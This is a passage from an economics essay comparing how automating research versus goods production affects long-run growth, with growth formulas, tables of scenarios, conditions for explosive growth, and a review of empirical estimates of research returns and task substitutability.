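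The growth forecast also assumes that deep learning spreads to all research. Besiroglu and colleagues accept that growth would speed up later if adoption were slow, and by less if current AI did not help in some fields.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) estimate AI's contribution to productivity in the United States and Europe by separating an innovation sector from the rest of the economy and letting AI raise that sector's productivity. This corresponds to a boost of size m, and so to a level effect. Besiroglu and colleagues get a growth effect because they also let machines take on a larger share of research and accumulate as output grows.

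## The same share in each sector, side by side

When σ is one and technology improves every task, automating a fifth of goods production raises the long-run growth rate by a quarter, and automating a fifth of research raises it by 11 percent if r and α are both one third. Each result assumes automation in only one sector. To compare the sectors on equal terms and find the effect of automating both, we need a formula that includes both f_Y and f_R.

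### One formula for both sectors

Let g be the long-run growth rate of output per person. After automation, the human tasks in goods production have a combined exponent of (1 − α)(1 − f_Y). The goods equation therefore ties technology growth to g:

g_A = (1 − α)(1 − f_Y) × g

As before, technology grows r times as fast as research input:

g_A = r × (n + f_R × g)

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for g gives

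g = r·n / [(1 − α)(1 − f_Y) − r·f_R]

Without automation, the denominator of the growth formula is 1 − α, labour's share of income. A smaller denominator means faster growth. Automating a share f_Y of the human tasks in goods production reduces the denominator by (1 − α) × f_Y, and automating a share f_R of research tasks reduces it by r × f_R. When the two shares are equal, automating research raises long-run growth more only if r exceeds 1 − α.

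Whether automating research or goods production makes output respond more to extra capital depends on r, the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research input rises by 1 percent. Let α, the exponent on capital in goods production, be 0.4, which leaves labour 60 percent of income, close to its recent level in the United States. Automating a fifth of the human goods tasks raises that exponent by a fifth of 0.6, so 1 percent more capital raises output by 0.12 percent more than before. If machines do a fifth of research instead, 1 percent more capital yields 0.2 percent more research input, which eventually raises technology, and with it output, by 0.2 × r percent. This is more than 0.12 percent only if r is above 0.6.

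The table shows long-run growth of output per person when α is 0.4 and the population grows by 1 percent a year. The lowest value of r is 1/3.1, or about 0.32, which comes from setting β to 3.1 and λ to 1.

| Automated share | r = 0.32 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54% | 1.00% | 1.67% |
| A fifth of goods tasks | 0.67% | 1.25% | 2.08% |
| A fifth of research tasks | 0.60% | 1.25% | 2.50% |
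| A fifth of both | 0.78% | 1.67% | 3.57% |

At the lowest r, automating goods production adds about twice as much to the growth rate as automating the same share of research, and machines would have to take over 37 percent of research to match the effect of automating a fifth of goods production. At r = 1, automating research adds twice as much as automating goods production.

Automating both sectors adds more than the sum of the separate gains. With r at one, the separate gains are 0.42 and 0.83 percentage points, or 1.25 in total, but automating both adds 1.90. Goods automation makes each improvement in technology lead to more capital. Some of that capital goes to laboratories, where automation lets it do research that used to need people.

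The break-even value of 0.6 assumes that people did all the research before the automation. If machines already do part of it, a fifth of the remaining human tasks is a smaller share of all research tasks, and the break-even becomes labour's share in goods divided by labour's share in research. American universities spend 6 percent of their research budgets on machines, which raises the break-even only to 0.64. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate a machine share of roughly 35 percent for computer vision, which raises it to 0.92.

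Automating goods production instead lowers the break-even value of r. Once machines have taken over half the human tasks in goods production, labour's share is down to 0.3. Automating a fifth of the remaining goods tasks then adds less than automating a fifth of research tasks if r is above 0.3.

### Where the growth effects disappear

All of this assumes that automation in each sector affects growth. Goods automation has no growth effect if σ in goods production is below one, or if it equals one but only human work keeps improving. Research automation has no growth effect if σ in research is below one. The table combines these cases, again with a fifth of tasks automated, r = 0.32 and α = 0.4.

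| | Research tasks are complements (σ below one) | Research is Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Goods automation changes levels only | Growth stays at 0.32%. Both sectors have level effects, and research's is larger only if r exceeds 1. | Only research automation raises growth, from 0.32% to 0.34%. |
| Goods automation has a growth effect | Only goods automation raises growth, from 0.54% to 0.67%. | Both raise growth from 0.54%: goods to 0.67%, research to 0.60%. Research's effect is larger only if r exceeds 0.6. |

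Growth starts lower in the upper row because output per person there grows only as fast as technology, without the extra push from capital.

Automating a fixed share of tasks has growth effects in both sectors only under strong assumptions. Firms and laboratories must always be able to make up for a shortage of people with more machines, however many they already have, and the machines in goods production must keep improving after they take over a task.

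If research is more flexible than the rest of the economy, only research automation raises long-run growth. For example, a hospital may always need nurses at the bedside, whatever equipment it buys, while a drug company may be able to get more and more out of each chemist by running more simulations. The evidence that research is more flexible comes only from computer vision, and the effect on growth is tiny. If σ in goods production is 0.5, automating a fifth of goods production eventually raises output by up to 56 percent. Automating the same share of research raises the growth rate by about 0.02 percentage points, which would take about 2,000 years to raise output by as much.

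If the flexible sector is goods production, only goods automation raises growth. Car makers can then keep adding better robots for each worker, but a laboratory cannot make up for a shortage of scientists with more equipment. Research automation still has a one-off effect on levels, and with σ at 0.5 in research, it leaves technology as much as 15 percent higher, and output 27 percent higher once capital has caught up. The faster growth from goods automation would take about 180 years to match that 27 percent gain. Although the growth effect is permanent and the level effect is not repeated, that difference is a poor guide to which matters more to people alive at the time.

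In the remaining case, people are bottlenecks everywhere. Jones and Tonetti assume this when they forecast that growth will accelerate very slowly, and they also assume that automation continues in both goods and ideas. If automation stops after a fifth of tasks, growth stops accelerating too.

The remaining question is which of the two level effects is larger. If σ is the same in both sectors, automating a fifth of the tasks multiplies goods output or research input by the same factor, m. Output ends up higher by a factor of m when the automation is in goods and m^r when it is in research, so the research effect is larger only if r exceeds one. With σ at 0.5 and r at 0.32, automating goods tasks raises output by at most 56 percent, and automating research tasks raises it by at most 15 percent.

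That gap is hard to close even if tasks substitute for one another more easily in research than in goods production. Suppose σ is 0.75 in research and only 0.3 in goods production. Automating a fifth of research tasks can then raise research input by a factor of 2.44, but output rises by at most 33 percent, compared with 38 percent from automating the same share of goods production. Research automation can yield more if machines stop improving, so that goods automation has only a level effect. There is then no ceiling to compute for goods automation, and its gain depends on how much cheaper machines are than workers. That gain was about 7 percent in the earlier example with cost savings of 27 percent.

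### When growth explodes

In the Cobb-Douglas cell, more automation in either sector shrinks the denominator of the formula for g. As it approaches zero, the growth rate rises without limit, and beyond zero the formula gives a negative number that means nothing as a growth rate. The economy no longer has a steady path. Rearranging the denominator gives the condition for this:

f_Y + f_R × r/(1 − α) > 1

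Automating a fifth of each sector falls well short of the condition for explosive growth, which requires the left-hand side to exceed one. It is only 0.31 at r = 0.32, 0.40 at r = 0.6 and 0.53 at r = 1. If machines take over the same share in both sectors, growth becomes explosive once that share passes 65 percent at r = 0.32, 50 percent at r = 0.6 or 37.5 percent at r = 1. Population growth does not appear in the condition, so growth would become explosive even with a constant population. If the left-hand side equals exactly one, a constant population gives steady growth.

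A version of this condition is the third of four examples of runaway growth in the chapter by Aghion and colleagues. In the notation used here, growth explodes if

[1 / ((1 − α)(1 − f_Y))] × [r × f_R] > 1

The left bracket is the percentage by which capital eventually rises when technology improves by 1 percent. The right bracket is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when capital grows by 1 percent. Their product is the further percentage gain in technology that a 1 percent improvement produces after one trip around the loop through capital. With half of the human tasks automated in each sector and α at 0.4, the further gain is 0.54 percent if r is 0.32, so the process fades, and 1.67 percent if r is one.

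The condition is correct, but the proof Aghion and colleagues published in 2019 contains an error. They multiplied the growth rate of capital by the growth rate of technology, then argued through a chain of inequalities that the growth rate of technology must be at least some positive power of its level, which would make output infinite at a finite date. Philip Trammell noticed that the last step fails and supplied a correct proof. Charles Jones has since marked the mistake in the margin of an online copy of the chapter.

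Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, presents a shorter proof, which the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found when Jones gave it the problem in December 2025. It starts by replacing capital and technology with two other quantities. Write c for labour's share after automation, (1 − α)(1 − f_Y), and define

x = K^c and z = A^β

When K is large, adding more of it has a diminishing effect on further growth in K, and something similar holds for A. Raising each to the right power removes its effect on its own growth. If the number of researchers is constant and machines don't wear out, the equations become

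increase in x per year = constant × z^(1/β)

increase in z per year = constant × x^(λ·f_R/c)

Each quantity now depends only on the other, and the product of the two exponents is again r·f_R/c. In the proof, combining the equations shows that the yearly increase in z is eventually at least a constant times z^η, where η is above one exactly when this product is above one.

An exponent above one is enough to make z infinite in finite time. With η = 2, a constant of one and z starting at 1, z reaches 2 after half a year, 4 after another quarter, 8 after another eighth, and infinity at the end of the year. Wear on machines doesn't change the result, because it removes only a fixed fraction of x each year and the feedback eventually outgrows that loss.

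No real economy will reach infinite output. The result means that growth keeps speeding up until the model stops describing the economy, at some point before the date in question.

Trammell and Korinek point out that the same loop may have operated before, with people in place of machines. For most of history, more output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer used a model of this kind to explain why world population grew faster and faster over a million years.

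### One advance, two different shares

Automating "the same share" of both sectors is a useful experiment, but a new generation of AI wouldn't necessarily automate the same share of each. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ranking tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold, which rises as computing improves. Goods production and research have different mixes of simple and complex tasks, so the same threshold gives a different automated share in each.

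They then derive a threshold beyond which growth explodes. In the notation here, this is the same condition as above with λ = 1, so r = 1/β. They also assume that σ is one in both sectors, that the saving rate and the split of capital between sectors stay constant, and that machines do not wear out. The numbers of workers and researchers are fixed, so population growth does not contribute to the explosion.

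Unequal shares change the break-even value of r. Korinek and Suh suggest that research tasks may be more complex on average. If AI can do half of the human tasks in goods production but only a fifth of those in research, automating research adds more to growth than automating goods production only if r exceeds 0.6 × 0.5/0.2 = 1.5. With the shares reversed, r only has to exceed 0.24. Language models may be closer to the second case, because they suit the work of scientists better than that of most other occupations.

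Korinek and Suh emphasise that sufficient automation of goods production leads to an explosion whatever the value of β, provided machines do some of the research. If machines do a tenth of the research and r is 0.32, for example, sufficient automation means taking over about 95 percent of the human tasks in goods production.

Land, minerals and energy could limit growth before then. Korinek and Suh expect such fixed resources eventually to limit both goods and ideas, and leave it to others to model all of these forces together. Trammell and Korinek are less worried about the near future, because natural resources receive under 5 percent of income and the share is not clearly rising. Suppose that share stays at 5 percent after machines have replaced all human work in goods production. Growth would still explode if machines did more than about 16 percent of research, even with r at 0.32. Resources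 would have to become much scarcer to prevent this, and Trammell and Korinek think they eventually might.

Davidson and colleagues extend the condition to an economy with many research sectors that improve one another's productivity.

### Automating all of one sector

For small shares, which sector matters more depends on r and σ. But after reviewing the main models, Trammell and Korinek concluded in 2025 that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, while fully automating research might not do so on its own.

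Full automation of production has such a large effect because it leaves no task that only people can do. Without such a task there is no bottleneck, so σ between people and machines no longer matters. Output becomes proportional to capital, Y = A × K, so doubling the number of machines doubles output, including the output of new machines. Capital then grows at s × A − δ, where s is the savings rate and δ is the depreciation rate, even without population growth or new ideas. If a million dollars' worth of machines produces a million dollars' worth of goods a year, people save 20 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 15 percent a year.

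The size of this jump depends on how productive the machines are. If they produced only a third of their own value each year, growth would be 1.7 percent. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge the exception for machines that reproduce slowly, but they expect better technology to overcome it, since firms would have a strong incentive to improve machines once human labor no longer limited what machines could produce.

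As long as people do all the research, that improvement could be slow. With r at 0.32 and population growing by 1 percent a year, technology doubles only about every 215 years. The growth rate would keep rising but stay finite at every date. Automating even part of research as well puts the economy over the threshold for an explosion in finite time. Trammell and Korinek therefore think that automating research would strongly accelerate the effects of automating production.

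Without production automation, the effect of research automation depends on r. In the Cobb-Douglas economy with α at 0.4, automating all research raises steady growth from 0.54 to 1.16 percent a year if r is 0.32, but makes growth explosive if r exceeds 0.6. This threshold, r = 1 − α, also determines which sector matters more when the automated share is small.

If goods production is limited by its human tasks, r has to exceed one, which is a stricter requirement. Trammell and Korinek leave open whether it would. They think this depends largely on how well automated research can run in parallel, and on whether it needs inputs, such as real-world data, that grow only with the economy. They think growth could become more explosive than anything production automation could cause, or could barely change.

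## How large research returns are and how much they change the answer

When σ is one in both sectors, automating a share of research raises long-run growth more than automating the same share of goods production only if r exceeds labour's share in goods, which is about 0.6 in the United States. Published values of r range from 0.05 to about 8. Much of that spread comes from differences in what economists count as research and how they measure technology.

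### Comparing research effort with progress

Nobody can double the number of researchers in the world and wait a century to see what happens. Economists instead compare how fast research effort grew over several decades with how fast technology grew. If technology grew at a steady rate throughout, the extra research must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The idea equation then gives

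r = λ/β = (growth of A) / (growth of R)

The 18-fold rise in research effort on computer chips works out to roughly 7 percent a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew 35 percent a year. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an r of 5, which means a β of 0.2 if λ is one.

Simple division overstates r when progress slows over the period. Suppose research effort quadruples, technology doubles and the growth rate of technology halves. Dividing one doubling of technology by two doublings of research effort gives an r of one half. But four times the effort produced half the growth, so ideas became eight times as hard to find. Since technology doubled over the same period, β is 3 and r is one third.

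*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for the whole American economy and for individual industries, products and firms. For the economy, it measures the "effective number of researchers" as spending on intellectual property products, which include research and software, divided by the average wage of male graduates. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra capital and labour do not explain, has stayed flat or fallen. With λ set to one, β is about 3.1 and r is 0.32.

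Other fields give very different results. Jones reports a β of 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, so r is only about 0.15. Bloom and colleagues also studied cotton, wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and the accounts of individual companies. They found β above zero in nearly every case, and the average was close to the figure for the whole economy.

The chip estimate of 5 measures transistors, so it is not comparable with the break-even of 0.6. Doubling the transistors on a chip does not double GDP, because the effect on GDP depends on the weight of chips in the economy.

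The pattern also appears outside the United States. The blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that applied the same method abroad. In 18 rich countries, the number of researchers doubled between 1980 and 2010, while TFP growth stayed near 1 percent a year until 2000 and then dropped. Dividing TFP growth by the growth in researchers gives an r of about 0.4, or less after allowing for the drop.

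*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) lists earlier estimates of r. Converted to r with λ at one, three values from a 2002 paper by Jones are 0.33, 0.2 and 0.05, and a 2014 estimate by Fernald and Jones is 0.38. The outlier is an r of about 8, implied by Peters's model of regional growth, which uses the resettlement of expelled Germans after the Second World War. If that held for a whole economy, population growth of 1 percent a year would support 8 percent annual growth in technology, about four times the rate at which American incomes have grown for 150 years. But regions that received many people may have gained for reasons that would not apply if the whole world's population grew, such as firms moving there from elsewhere.

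### More researchers, lower average ability

Ekerdt and Wu think the usual estimates of r are too low because they assume all researchers are equally able. Between 1960 and 2017 the share of American workers doing research rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. If the most able people were already in research in 1960, later recruits were weaker on average, which would explain part of the fall in output per researcher. That part of the fall ends once the share of workers in research stops rising, so it should not count towards β, which describes a permanent effect.

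Nobody recorded the ability of researchers in 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. In a survey that followed American graduates from 2010 to 2015, people who left research had earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed, so people on the margin of research seem to be weaker than the average researcher. Earnings among graduates also became more unequal as the share of workers with a degree rose from 10.5 to 37 percent, which is consistent with colleges admitting people of lower ability.

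A model that matches these facts implies that the average ability of researchers fell by 49 percent. The expansion of college accounts for the whole fall. Graduates' choices between research and other jobs slightly raised average ability, because the share of graduates working in research fell from 5.6 to 3.7 percent.

Ekerdt and Wu put growth in the number of researchers at 2.6 percent a year and use 1.5 percent as a representative rate for TFP growth. Dividing TFP growth by researcher growth gives an r of 0.58. A 49 percent fall in ability over 57 years is about 1.2 percent a year, so research effort adjusted for ability grew by only 1.4 percent a year, which raises r to 1.08.

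Both growth rates behind this result are open to question. Ekerdt and Wu also report that the number of researchers rose sixfold, which works out to 3.1 percent a year over 57 years, not 2.6. The 1.5 percent rate for TFP growth is high compared with the 1 percent Jones uses for the past half century and the 1.2 percent Besiroglu and colleagues used. The table shows the correction applied to each combination of growth rates.

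| Growth in number of researchers | Corrected for ability? | TFP growth 1.0% | TFP growth 1.2% | TFP growth 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | No | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 2.6% | Yes | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.08 |
| 3.1% | No | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 3.1% | Yes | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

Every uncorrected value is below the break-even of 0.6, and all but one of the corrected values are above it. So whether automating research does more for growth than automating goods production depends largely on whether the correction is right.

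The estimate from Bloom and colleagues needs the same correction. They divide research spending by the average graduate wage. If graduates become less able, that wage lags behind the pay for a given amount of skill, so the division counts too many effective researchers. Ekerdt and Wu's correction raises r by a factor of 1.85, which would take the estimate from 0.32 to 0.6, the break-even value. The factor is smaller if research effort grew faster. With the 3 percent growth in research and 1 percent growth in ideas that Jones uses, r rises from 0.33 to 0.55.

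The weakest step is the assumption that graduates' earnings became more unequal only because their abilities did. Computers or global markets could also have raised the pay of the best graduates, in which case ability fell by less than 49 percent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge the assumption and check their result against other work. Their model implies that the extra pay for a degree would have been 32 percent higher if graduates' ability had not declined between 1960 and 2000, close to an independent estimate of 30 percent. They also cite Denmark, where the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially after the country expanded PhD places in 2002.

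In an appendix updated in July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence from patents and test scores. American inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Scientists and engineers in a survey cohort that began in 1997 also scored lower on an aptitude test than those in a 1979 cohort, while other workers' scores barely changed.

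The test scores are better evidence of falling ability than the patent results. Ekerdt and Wu concede that the latter could reflect a growing burden of knowledge, where each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. That burden would be one way ideas get harder to find, so it belongs in β, and removing it would make the estimate of r too high.

### Two units for technology

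Economists measure technology in two units, and mixing them up can reverse the conclusion. In one, total factor productivity (TFP), A improves every task. In the other, A improves only human work, and raising it by 1 percent eventually raises output per worker by 1 percent. With α at 0.4, raising TFP by 1 percent eventually raises output per worker by 1/0.6, or 1.67 percent.

Dividing an r in TFP units by 1 − α therefore converts it to output-per-worker units. The 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues becomes 0.53, and the break-even rises from 0.6 to 1. An r of 0.8 is above the break-even if it refers to TFP, but below it if it refers to output per worker.

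Jones's survey contains two values of r of about one third, in different units. The first comes from a β of 3 and compares research effort with TFP growth. The second is used in the growth accounting for the United States since 1950, which measures technology in output-per-worker units, so it corresponds to only 0.2 in TFP units. Jones assumes the second value there rather than estimating it.

Ekerdt and Wu use the TFP series from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so their 1.08 should be compared with 0.6. But their model has no capital and treats 1 percent more TFP as 1 percent more income. With 1 percent annual population growth, they forecast long-run income growth of 0.58 percent without the correction and 1.08 percent with it. Adding capital, with α at 0.4, raises these forecasts to about 1 and 1.8 percent.

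The unit used to measure r also explains why two earlier results differ. With r and α both at one third, automating a fifth of research raised growth by 7 percent if technology improved only human work and by 11 percent if it improved every task. An r of one third in TFP units equals one half in output-per-worker units, and using one half in the formula for the 7 percent case also gives 11 percent.

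### What the data cannot separate

We can estimate the ratio of λ to β from data on steady growth, but not the two numbers separately. An r of 0.32 fits a λ of 1 with a β of 3.1, or a λ of 0.5 with a β of about 1.6. In the second case, researchers duplicate more of each other's work, but ideas get harder to find more slowly. Ekerdt and Wu make the same point about their model, in which a low λ and a high β hold back long-run growth in the same way.

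Separating λ from β requires a sudden change in research effort. The immediate response of progress would reveal λ, and how fast that response fades would reveal β. Besiroglu and colleagues' study of computer vision offers a hint about λ. Their exponents on computation and skill add up to about 0.45, which would imply a β of about 1.4 if r is 0.32. But they compared projects within a single field, so they could not measure how much whole teams duplicate each other's work.

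Long-run growth depends only on r, so this gap in the data doesn't affect the formulas. It does matter for estimating how long the effects take and for analyzing machines, which could change λ.

Jones describes a second ambiguity. Growth from ideas was roughly 1 percent a year, and economists have to infer both r and the true growth of research effort from that one number. r is one half if research effort grew by 2 percent a year, one third if it grew by 3 percent, and one fifth if it grew by 5 percent.

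The true growth rate of research is hard to measure. Official statistics usually leave out the work of starting a new company, which Jones thinks should arguably count as research. Ekerdt and Wu note that some companies with a history of rapid growth, such as Walmart, report no research spending at all. Missing a constant fraction of research would not affect r, since the growth rate would be the same, but the estimate is wrong if that fraction changes. American firms also use ideas from Germany, Japan and China. If research there grew faster than in the United States, including it lowers r.

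*Should-Read*, a short comment by the American think tank Equitable Growth on an earlier version of Bloom and colleagues' paper, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find when progress is measured in percentage improvements, but questions that benchmark. The objection has some force for chips, where β is 0.2 and a research team of fixed size adds more transistors each year than it did in 1971, even though the percentage gain is smaller. With a β of 3 for the whole economy, a fixed team's absolute contribution also shrinks, so ideas would be harder to find by either measure.

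Ekerdt and Wu's corrected β is 0.93, which means that a researcher of given ability adds almost the same absolute amount to technology as in 1960. In that sense, one could fairly say that ideas have not become harder to find. This description doesn't change r, which is still 1.08, and steady percentage growth would still need more research effort every year.

### Whether machines would have the same returns

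The estimates for the whole economy come from decades when people did nearly all the research. Applying them to research done by machines assumes that a 1 percent increase in machine research is worth the same as a 1 percent increase in human research.

One reason to expect higher research returns from machines is that they can be copied. As a university hires more chemists, it probably has to accept weaker ones, but every copy of an AI chemist is as good as the first. Expanding machine research therefore avoids the fall in average researcher quality that Ekerdt and Wu found, so if they are right about the past, their higher estimate of r is the better guide to machines. Copying the best researcher instead of an average one also raises research input, but only once, and it doesn't change r.

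Machines could also waste less effort. Human teams often work on the same problem without knowing it, whereas one large system could divide up the work and share each result at once. How much this would help depends on λ, which the data do not identify. If λ is 0.5 for people, raising it to 1 would double r from 0.32 to 0.64, just above the break-even. If λ is already 1, avoiding duplicated work would not raise it further, but λ might still exceed 1 if a single system with ten times the computing power achieved more than ten separate ones. With a λ of 1.5 and a β of 3.1, r would be 0.48.

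Identical copies might also do worse than people, because a thousand copies of one model could pursue the same idea and run the same experiment, which would lower λ.

The main reason to expect lower returns is that research needs more than thinking. When the number of human researchers grew in the twentieth century, laboratories, field trials and patient records grew with it, and the estimates of r attribute their contribution to researchers. A sudden increase in machine researchers would add only thinking. Suppose thinking and real-world data contribute equally to research, each with an exponent of one half. A hundredfold increase in thinking then raises research input only tenfold. With r at one third, technology eventually rises by a factor of 2.2 instead of 4.6, even assuming that extra thinking can always make up for missing data.

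This shortage of data is worst during a burst in which machine research grows much faster than the economy. It matters less over the long run, because a richer economy produces more data, just as it produces more computers. But economic growth doesn't speed up experience that takes calendar time, such as a drug trial that follows patients for ten years.

These arguments don't cancel out neatly, and I know of no way to net them off from the historical record.

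### How the answer changes with r

The table gives long-run growth of output per person from the formula r·n/(1 − r·f_R), assuming the population grows by 1 percent a year. Here r is in output-per-worker units, and the second column converts it to TFP units using α = 0.4. The figure in brackets is the factor by which automation multiplies growth.

| r (output per worker) | Same r (TFP) | No automation | 10% of research | 20% of research | 50% of research |
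|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.32% | 0.33% (1.03) | 0.34% (1.07) | 0.38% (1.19) |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60% | 0.64% (1.06) | 0.68% (1.14) | 0.86% (1.43) |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00% | 1.11% (1.11) | 1.25% (1.25) | 2.00% (2.00) |

When automating goods production has a growth effect, it multiplies growth by 1/(1 − f_Y) whatever the value of r. For shares of 10, 20 and 50 percent, the multipliers are 1.11, 1.25 and 2, the same as in the bottom row. Automating goods production therefore raises growth more than automating research does in the upper two rows. The two have equal effects when r is 1, and automating research has the larger effect when r is above 1.

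With the estimate from Bloom and colleagues, 0.53 in these units, automating a fifth of research tasks speeds up growth by 12 percent, about half the 25 percent from automating a fifth of goods production. The two effects would be equal if their estimate were 1.85 times as large. With Ekerdt and Wu's own figure of 1.8, research automation speeds up growth by 56 percent, more than twice the effect of goods automation.

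If goods automation changes only the level of output, research automation does more for long-run growth at any positive r.

If research tasks are gross complements, a higher r only makes the level effect larger. With σ at 0.5, automating a fifth of research tasks can raise the technology level by at most 15 percent when r is 0.32, 31 percent when r is 0.6, and 56 percent when r is 1.

The value of r also determines whether automating research alone can make growth explosive. In the Cobb-Douglas case, growth becomes explosive once f_R exceeds 1/r. If r is 0.53, even full automation of research is not enough, and if r is 1, partial automation is not enough. If r is 1.8, growth becomes explosive once machines do more than about 56 percent of research, even with no new automation in goods production.

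## Tasks that stay human as bottlenecks

Whether automating a fixed share of research raises long-run growth or only the level of technology depends on whether σ is below one. Economists have a lot of evidence on σ in goods production but very little in research.

### Goods production

Most studies estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how much more capital firms use per worker when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 review by Gechert and colleagues, which puts the average elasticity at about 0.3. They also cite Young (2025), who finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021), who find 0.5 to 0.7.

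These estimates are probably too high for σ, the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, a firm can shift towards goods that need less labour or hand a human task to a machine. The estimates include both responses, but σ covers only the shift between tasks, with the division of work between people and machines held fixed. Jones and Tonetti therefore use 0.3. The ceiling on the gain from automating a fifth of goods production is a factor of 1.38 if σ is 0.3 and 2.1 if it is 0.7.

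Spending on computers also suggests that computing cannot easily stand in for other tasks. If it could, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of income that American businesses paid for information technology, which rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that unlimited software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer if σ is 0.5, because software is 2 percent of GDP. If σ is 0.3, the gain would be less than 1 percent.

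Growth accounting also points to a σ below one. Between 1950 and 2023, labour productivity in American business grew by 2.3 percent a year, while capital productivity, measured the same way, fell by 1 percent a year. Retail and software show the same pattern. If tasks are complements, capital's measured productivity can fall without machines getting worse, because each newly automated task spreads the existing capital more thinly. In agriculture and computer manufacturing, capital's measured productivity rose, which Jones and Tonetti attribute either to general progress or to fast-improving machines that took over few new tasks.

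AI might differ from older machines at first. *AI and Scale* (2026) models computer vision, where training a system is a large fixed cost that mainly pays off for big firms. As computing gets cheaper, automation in the model reaches 23 percent of firms, which employ 60 percent of workers, by 2035. The elasticity between labour and AI starts above one and later falls below it, so labour's share of income drops and then recovers. If that is right, an estimate of σ from the early years of AI would be too high for the long run.

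### Research

No study seems to directly measure how well laboratory equipment replaces researchers across many fields. The closest is Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), who estimated σ from differences in the people working on each project. It was below one in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields they studied, and about 0.5 in the median field. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, relies on this estimate and argues that the same logic applies to machines. That is plausible, but a laboratory that can buy as much equipment as it likes differs from a team of people with different strengths.

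He also points out that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics hasn't sped up by anything like that much. But even with σ at one, a billionfold improvement in a task with a weight of 1 percent raises research input by only 23 percent. The example therefore can't be used to tell a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1 unless matrix algebra is a large part of economics, though it does rule out a σ well above one.

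Besiroglu and colleagues found a σ of about one in computer vision, but they measured how well computing replaces skill within a single project. Whitfill and Wu studied frontier AI research as a whole in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, computing power and researchers are strong substitutes, but σ falls to about zero when they account for the growing size of experiments.

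The same history can support both results because they measure computing in different units. AI companies have bought far more computing power per researcher as it has become cheaper, which looks like substituting computing for researchers. But if a useful experiment has to be about as large as the newest model, each experiment needs more computing every year, and the number of experiments per researcher has grown much less. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on research computing and wages are limited. Neither estimate deserves much confidence until someone runs a controlled experiment, as they plan to do.

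If their second model is right, software that did all of the researchers' thinking would still have to wait for computers to run the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists data and the computing power for training as further possible limits on AI research.

### How much faster research could go

In Benjamin Jones's model, bottlenecks limit the speed of research. The speed-up depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and σ.

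Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines do half of all research tasks for a third of the budget. A machine must then do a task for a quarter of what a person would cost. At this σ, the cost of a unit of research is the square of the average of the square roots of the task costs. If a human task costs 1, that average is half of √0.25 plus half of √1, or 0.75. If machines of the same quality take over a fifth of the human tasks, they do 60 percent of all tasks, the average falls to 0.7, and the same budget buys (0.75/0.7)² ≈ 1.15 times as much research.

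The table gives the initial speed-up for other cases.

| Human research tasks that machines take over | Machines as productive as now | Ten times as productive | Unlimited productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| A fifth | 1.15 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Half | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nine tenths | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |

Even unlimited machine productivity speeds up research by a factor of only 2.25, because people still do half of the tasks. A tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines take over slightly more than half of the tasks people still do, however productive the machines are. Jones concludes that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

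The top right of the table is probably too optimistic, because the machines he counts include buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't improve. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the limit falls from 2.25 to 1.44. With the 6 percent machine share of American universities, the limit would be 1.13.

These initial speed-ups also fade as ideas get harder to find. With r at 0.32, the 15 percent boost from automating a fifth of the human tasks eventually leaves technology about 4.5 percent higher. With machines ten times as productive, the gain is about 30 percent.

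Bottlenecks also arise when research results reach the economy. If AI speeds up software design but not drug trials or construction, the slower fields hold back overall growth, just as slow tasks hold back a single project.

### Why a rising share keeps raising growth

The same σ gives a different result when machines keep taking over more tasks. In the earlier example, with σ at 0.5, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human research tasks every year and research input grows by an extra 2 percent. Half of that comes from there being fewer scarce tasks, and half from researchers putting more work into each of the others. In general, if machines take over a fraction q of the remaining tasks each year, automation raises research input at the rate

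g_C = q/(1 − σ)

The number of researchers also grows at n, so research input grows at g_C + n. In the long run, as Aghion and colleagues show for the case λ = 1,

growth of technology = r × (g_C + n)

Each year's automation still has only a level effect. With r at 0.32, 2 percent more research input eventually raises technology by 0.64 percent and then stops contributing to growth. But as long as another batch of tasks is automated every year, technology grows 0.64 percentage points a year faster than the 0.32 percent it would otherwise.

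Automating a fixed fifth of tasks is the same as running this process for about 22 years and then stopping, so growth returns to r·n once the last level effects are complete.

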